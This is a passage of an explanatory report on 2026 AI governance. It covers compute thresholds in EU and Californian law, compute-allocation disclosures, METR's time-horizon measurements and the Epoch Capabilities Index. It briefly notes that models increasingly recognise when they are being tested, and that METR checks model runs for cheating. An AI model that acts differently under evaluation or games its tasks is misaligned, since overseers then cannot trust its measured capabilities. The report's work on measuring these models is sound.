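# Measuring AI capability growth and controlling access to frontier models in international governance

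## What is measured, what is controlled, and which forums are involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In 2026, governments and international bodies were trying to measure how fast such models improve and to decide who may use them. Access rules require some kind of measurement, because they have to specify which models they cover.

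### From training to release

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, also called parameters) so that the fragment that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, because all of it helps with prediction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reports that this stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

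The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The developer gives the model questions or tasks and rewards it for good answers or completed work, which shifts its weights toward whatever earned the reward. People can judge the results, or a program can do so by checking a sum or running code. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from work after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before answering, though larger pretraining runs still helped. A measure that covers only one stage can therefore miss progress in another.

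Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before the run begins. Pretraining loss is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so better models have lower loss. It is calculated as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

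A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write an attack on a bank's servers but refuse to do so. Policy debates often use two summaries of such tests. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A capability index combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, so that people can compare models released at different times. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

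Most people use a finished model through a chat product. Businesses connect their own software to it through a programming interface, and a developer may give a few chosen users a private preview. In each case the developer normally runs the model or controls the service that runs it, so it can apply safeguards meant to prevent harmful use, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks. When a developer publishes open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, and the developer can no longer control its use or recall it. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily. Developers also use models internally before any release, and outsiders know very little about that use.

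Under tiered access, different classes of user get different models, or the same model with different safeguards. Chatham House reported in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that in July 2026 the American developer Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to the public worldwide but limiting Mythos 5, which Anthropic said had weaker safeguards, to a selected group. The selected group was part of a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Under licensed access, a public authority must approve a model's release or its use by certain people. Pacing, which begins earlier in the process, means deliberately moderating how fast developers build or release more capable models.

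### Why governments want both

A measure of growth tells a government how long it has. Bengio and colleagues reported that by late 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The UN's scientific panel put the doubling time for software tasks at roughly four to seven months, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Start from half an hour and double every seven months, and after two years the figure is a little over five hours. Double every four months and it is 32 hours, most of a working week. Two years is not long for legislation, and a rule written for the slow case could be badly out of date in the fast one. (This is arithmetic on a trend, and the trend may bend either way.)

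Governments also want measurements so that they can set thresholds, the values above which a duty or restriction applies. Without a threshold, a ministry has to decide case by case, usually late. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

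The wish to control access comes mainly from concern about two kinds of misuse, hacking and the development of biological or chemical weapons. In a competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose models in their operations. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026), the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." For biological and chemical weapons, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons.

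The same models also have many beneficial uses. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities in a program before attackers do, and may need the same models to find them. Researchers and doctors also use these systems, as do firms whose governments want them to grow. Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. If that is unknown, nobody can say in general whether restricting access makes a country safer, and much will depend on whom the restriction excludes.

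President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bases an access rule on a measurement. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies are to use this process to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. A model that was very capable in biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot check what the threshold is.

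Companies must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Because this duty begins during development, it has to be based on a quantity that can be known before the model is finished. A test of the finished model would come too late.

### The forums and what they can compel

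The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only forum that recurs in these debates and can compel a developer to do anything. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk and, in the extreme case, have a model withdrawn from the European market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that ignores an information request or refuses access, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million. The powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. But Christoph judged the office badly understaffed for its task, and the European Commission describes talks with providers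 as its preferred tool.

The United Nations has two AI bodies, and neither can make binding rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research in one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and their job does not include testing models. In their first report, they found that capabilities were growing faster than governments' ability to understand and test them, according to Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026). The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gathers governments, companies and researchers for up to two days a year and ends in a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body covers military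 AI. The UN does offer all 193 member states a seat. One of the Dialogue's co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, told UN News that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", which leaves the rest with a lot of questions (Global Issues carried the interview in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)).

The Group of Seven (G7), whose members are the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, issues declarations without legal force, but its leaders can direct their own officials. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that at Evian in June 2026 the leaders told finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess what frontier models could do to financial stability, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google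 DeepMind joined a working session at the summit, which the G7 Research Group counts as a first.

National AI institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network adopted its present name in December 2025, dropping the word "safety", according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network can agree on how to test a model but cannot require a company to provide one. The American institute, CAISI, tests models before release under agreements with the developers.

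The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The group has no authority over developers, but its members share secrets that the other forums do not. Their security ministers met in Sydney in August 2026. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, they committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed the threshold question of which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny.

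Talks between the United States and China resumed in 2026 after more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Beijing referred to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That would bring measurement into the talks. So far the two sides have promised to talk and to warn each other, but neither has gained a right to inspect the other's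 models. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### 2026 in outline

- April–May: Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected partners; Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open an AI dialogue.
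- June: Trump signs the order on covered frontier models; Washington restricts, then frees, two Anthropic models; the G7 meets at Evian.
- July: The UN panel reports and the Global Dialogue holds its first session; in Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement for a China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization.
- August: The EU AI Office's enforcement powers begin; Five Eyes ministers meet in Sydney.
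- September: The United States and China hold their first AI dialogue since 2024 and agree on an incident channel.
- November: Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen.

Advocates of measuring training compute want a number that regulators can have before a model exists. Others would test the model's abilities, since those cause the harm. A newer proposal is for developers to agree on a shared limit for pretraining loss. Companies, state institutes and international bodies all have some claim to do the measuring, whichever measure is adopted.

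Some people trust developers to decide who gets access to frontier models, because developers know their models and can see how they are used. Others want a government to approve releases, because they think a private company should not decide a question of national security. Governments without frontier developers of their own press for a share of access, and supporters of open release doubt that restrictions hold long enough to justify their drawbacks.

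These views differ on two unresolved questions. The first is how well any access control can separate misuse from legitimate use, since a request to find the flaw in a piece of server software can look the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker. The second is whether any measurement is reliable enough to trigger rules that rival states will keep, since each state would have to believe a figure that the other reports.

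## The case for using training compute as the yardstick

The best argument for regulating by training compute is probably that a developer can calculate it before a run starts, when nobody yet knows how well the finished model will find software flaws or plan a virology experiment. A duty that depends on a test result may not apply until the developer's own staff are already using the model.

Compute is also a single number, and engineers in Beijing and San Francisco would calculate it in much the same way. Training leaves physical traces (chips, buildings, electricity bills), so an outsider can check a reported figure, at least roughly, without seeing the model or its training data.

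Training compute is a useful yardstick only if it is related to capability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as training compute grew, by about a tenth for every tenfold increase. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that regulators rely on such scaling laws when they treat compute as a proxy for capability and potential harm, and use it to select models for closer evaluation, reporting and incident monitoring. The paper calls this method "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

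### Estimating the figure

The usual estimate of pretraining compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

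Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ operations

This is above the European Union's line of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California uses.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster performs 4×10¹⁸ operations a second and needs 9 million seconds, or about 104 days, for the run above. If the two estimates differ widely, an inspector has reason to ask why.

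Both have weaknesses. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and N should then count only the parameters each token uses. An outsider who uses the total will overestimate compute, perhaps several times over. Chips also run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, so two runs with the same number of operations may have needed quite different amounts of hardware.

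### The lines in the law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that providers of models above this threshold have to evaluate them and assess the risks. The count is cumulative and, under Recital 111, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

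The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. The Commission may designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The Commission can also amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, as algorithms and hardware improve.

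California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 is less flexible than the EU's rules because it gives no agency a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold, and changing the threshold requires a new statute.

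New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois has enacted its own frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The first American rule of this kind, President Biden's 2023 executive order, required developers to report training runs above the same threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to settle which companies to cover. If the law is meant to gather evidence, a coverage rule that misses important models is a serious defect, because the state will learn least about the models it did not foresee.

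### How efficiency erodes a threshold

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation, but researchers keep finding architectures, data and training methods that achieve the same capability with less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.7×10²⁴ operations in a year and 2.8×10²³ in two years.

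For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.1×10²³ operations by the 6ND formula. So two years after a model crosses the European threshold, a developer using as many operations as GPT-3 took could match that model while staying far below the threshold. The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about 15 months of progress at the same rate.

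A single yearly factor is a simplification, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a new architecture makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, gains measured at the frontier overstate how quickly smaller developers catch up, and a threshold still decays, but more slowly than the sixfold figure implies.

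*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites a warning by Hooker from the same year that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. When *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in February 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One could then defend the number as a threshold that the next generation of models would cross as training budgets grew.

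Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the scaling-laws researcher who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. In his view, that progress has made training compute an inadequate indicator of what a model can do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's article also predicts a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

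This is especially awkward for the American state laws, because a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations falls under the European presumption but outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ operations, so a few may be getting close to the European threshold too.

"Most" is vague, however, and it matters which models are the exceptions. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold still covers the most capable models but misses the tier below. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3×10²⁶ operations and that newer methods might cut that to a third, in which case a rival would still need 10²⁶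 to match it. These are guesses, and Nesov had just had to halve an earlier estimate after the disclosure, which was that Anthropic trained a previous Claude series on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. Outside estimates evidently have wide margins of error, which weakens the claim that anyone can check a developer's number.

Plan A, one proposal for a lasting international regime, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. In the same thread, backslashN worried that if frontier models need so little compute, dangerous training may soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Another commenter drew the milder conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes and any pause would therefore be shorter. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the really dangerous capabilities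 need, but nobody in the discussion had a measurement of that.

### Compute outside the pretraining run

The 6ND formula covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task, using roughly two operations per parameter per token, and the developer then trains it on the results. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, generating ten trillion tokens of attempts would add 8×10²⁴ operations, a little over a fifth of the pretraining compute, before counting the training on those results. Outsiders have no good way to know how many attempts the model generated.

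The law can deal with reinforcement learning compute by counting it, as SB 53 does. According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the numbers are not low because it was left out. The harder problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add the same amount of ability as one used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing alone does not establish the cause, but if the training method contributed, a total of operations would have missed a good part of the change.

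Training compute excludes inference compute, which the model uses after training to answer a question or carry out a task. A user who lets a model work a hundred times longer on a problem may get a much better result, even though the model's training compute is unchanged. Heim and Koessler mention another kind of threshold that would cover this case. It would apply to the possession of computing infrastructure, whether the owner uses it to train models or to run them, but would be less informative about any particular model.

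### What the defenders answer

Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law. To keep pace with sixfold annual gains, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by about 14% every month. That is conceivable under the European procedure, but hardly so if a legislature has to vote on every cut.

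Each cut to the compute threshold also brings in more old, weak or specialised models whose developers happened to train them inefficiently, along with more universities and small firms. A revenue test like California's exempts small firms, including any that build something dangerous. And a threshold that falls sixfold a year tracks a constant level of capability only if the sixfold estimate is right, so the regulator still needs a good measure of capability, if only to set the threshold.

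A compute threshold only has to identify models for closer examination, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defends using compute for this purpose. It concedes that compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is, and argues that regulators should not base high-stakes decisions directly on compute. A compute filter is cheap, can be applied early, and spares most developers any contact with the regulator. Evaluations can then determine whether the selected models are dangerous.

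This defence works well against false alarms, because an evaluation can clear a harmless model that crossed the compute threshold. It helps much less with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody evaluates it. The European Commission can partly fix this with its power to designate models, if it notices the model in time. California may go further, having published recommendations in November 2026 for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature does apply such standards to every AI company, the 10²⁶ threshold will matter much less.

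### Counting a whole company's compute

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the link between the total compute used in a single training run and the resulting model has weakened. Researchers at the AI Futures Project had already proposed a different measure, which is how a company divides all its compute between making models more capable and everything else.

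Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing AI development needs a verified record of how developers allocate their compute. A company that promises to delay a training run, or not to use its newest model for research, could break the promise on chips that no auditor is watching. Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs alone would be a poor way to slow AI development. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and the unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability when the next run went ahead, or leak to other developers. A limit on research compute would slow these algorithmic improvements, which a threshold on a single training run cannot do.

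*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out how a company would produce the figures. The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and who started the job. For research jobs, it also records details such as the code and datasets. For customers' jobs, it records the model and the number of tokens, but keeps no transcript where it has promised not to retain the customer's data.

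The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the category crisply. In their illustration, capability research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, and safeguard classifiers and other research 4% each, while 7% sits idle. (The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the company also trains on.)

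Next, the company discloses its figures in a report, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities. Dean and Larsen would start by putting these reports in the framework that SB 53 already requires, then move them somewhere with real liability, such as financial filings. Finally, an independent auditor checks the report. Lifland divides this check into two tasks, confirming that the visible chips did what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones.

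Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would have strong incentives to game it. They worry most about work done on outside compute and capability research labeled as something else. They expect additional auditing measures to limit the error to about 6%, even against determined evasion, but nobody has yet run such a system.

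Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. Larsen and Dean, in a blog post introducing the proposal, consider a cap of 15% on capability research from January 2027 and estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would be tolerable for telling 15% from 64%, but not for policing a close race between rivals. A cap on the share of compute also doesn't limit the total, so a company that quadrupled its stock of chips could do as much research at 15% as it once did at 60%.

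The authors published quickly, have little confidence in any given detail, and expect a year's delay to be too short by itself. Elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, later judged a cap about as good as, or slightly better than, making companies wait before they use new models for research, and would ideally combine the two. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought it very possible that California would pass a limit on the share of compute used for research, or something similar, early in 2027.

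An allocation report would show how hard a company is trying to build better models, but not how good its models have become. Lifland accepts this, and considers capability measurements necessary for some pacing proposals and highly desirable for all of them.

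## The case for measuring what models can do

If a government fears that a model could break into a bank's systems, it can test the model on a copy of them. The test then measures the same ability that the rule is meant to control. Testing the finished model also picks up gains that a count of training operations misses, whether they came from a better algorithm, longer thinking at the time of use or a technique that nobody outside the company knows. It can show that a small model is dangerous or that a large one is harmless. Regulators also don't have to keep lowering a capability threshold, since the ability to take over a server will be about as dangerous in 2028 as it is now.

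Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, already contains a rule of this kind, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model development effort crosses this threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation of research is a plausible cause. A count of operations could not express this threshold, but applying it requires someone to measure the rate of progress.

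### Timing tasks on people

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at showing growth. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 13.4% when the benchmark was released, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Models obviously improved, but it is hard to say what the last 30 points mean, and scores will stop rising near 100% even if models keep improving.

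METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, chose to measure difficulty in human working time. Kwa and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group applies it. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to finish as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one slow person does not drag the figure up much.)

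The model then makes six attempts at each task, working through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

p is the probability of success, and t is the time the task takes people. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When a task takes people time h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

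*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the same paper under its earlier title, reports an 80% horizon roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, a little over a third of four-hour tasks, and about one in eight 20-hour tasks. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The reliability needed depends on the use. One success in eight may be enough for an attacker who can try again after a failure, but it would not be enough for a hospital.

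A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to the code, so METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelance contractor rather than an employee who knows the project, who would need less time.

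*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason why horizons might grow exponentially. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model fails each step with probability ε, and that one failure ruins the task. The longest task it can complete with probability q then has

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

steps. For q = 50%, an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% allows about 690. Errors tend to fall as a power of training compute, and developers have increased compute exponentially, so the horizon rises exponentially too. On this account, a spectacular rise in task length and a steady fall in errors are the same event. The account is too simple, though. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, where METR found a fifth, and it cannot explain why GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length.

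### How fast the horizon grows

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It found the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, estimated that the horizon was now growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

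The slowdown has not shown up yet. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main numbers, taken from a report in The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

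Over any period, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings. Starting from a 40-hour week, two more years would give:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | Resulting task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11 times | about 11 weeks |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | about 15 months |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100 times | about 2 years |

The difference between a one-quarter project and a two-year project comes entirely from the doubling time, so the accuracy of that estimate matters. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift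 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts in which people failed would raise them by 28–47%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little more than four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes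 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60, so models crossed this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up in those years. It cannot explain the rise from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling about every 3.7 months, because all of that growth was above the flat stretch.

### Why measurement is getting harder

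A test can locate a model's limit only if it contains tasks the model fails. By January 2026, METR had relatively few such tasks left. Its suite had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them; the other times were estimates. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

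This made the error bars much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at the November pace. A regulator with a threshold of 20 hours could not have said whether Opus 4.6 was over it. METR (2026) openly acknowledged this kind of uncertainty, adding "we mean those error bars" when it gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

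The trend can be real even though the intervals are wide. In January Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 was halfway to the central forecast within weeks. The working-week figure is about equal to her 80th percentile, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

The November suite has much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, according to Faisal. This is largely because timing people is expensive and slow. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes at least 120 hours of skilled work, and fifty such tasks would take nearly three working years. Unless METR hired many people at once, the models would have improved by ten doublings by then at the present rate.

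METR also added open-ended tasks, whose answers no program can check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has few tasks of this sort, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. An expert has to judge the work on each task, and experts disagree.

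### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human timings. It combines benchmark scores that already exist, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress. They model each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a large α, so scores on it shoot up as soon as models are good enough. One with a mixture of easy and hard questions has a small α.

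Take an easy test, a hard test and four invented models. The scale needs a zero and a unit, so set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. (Ho and colleagues do this with WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning.)

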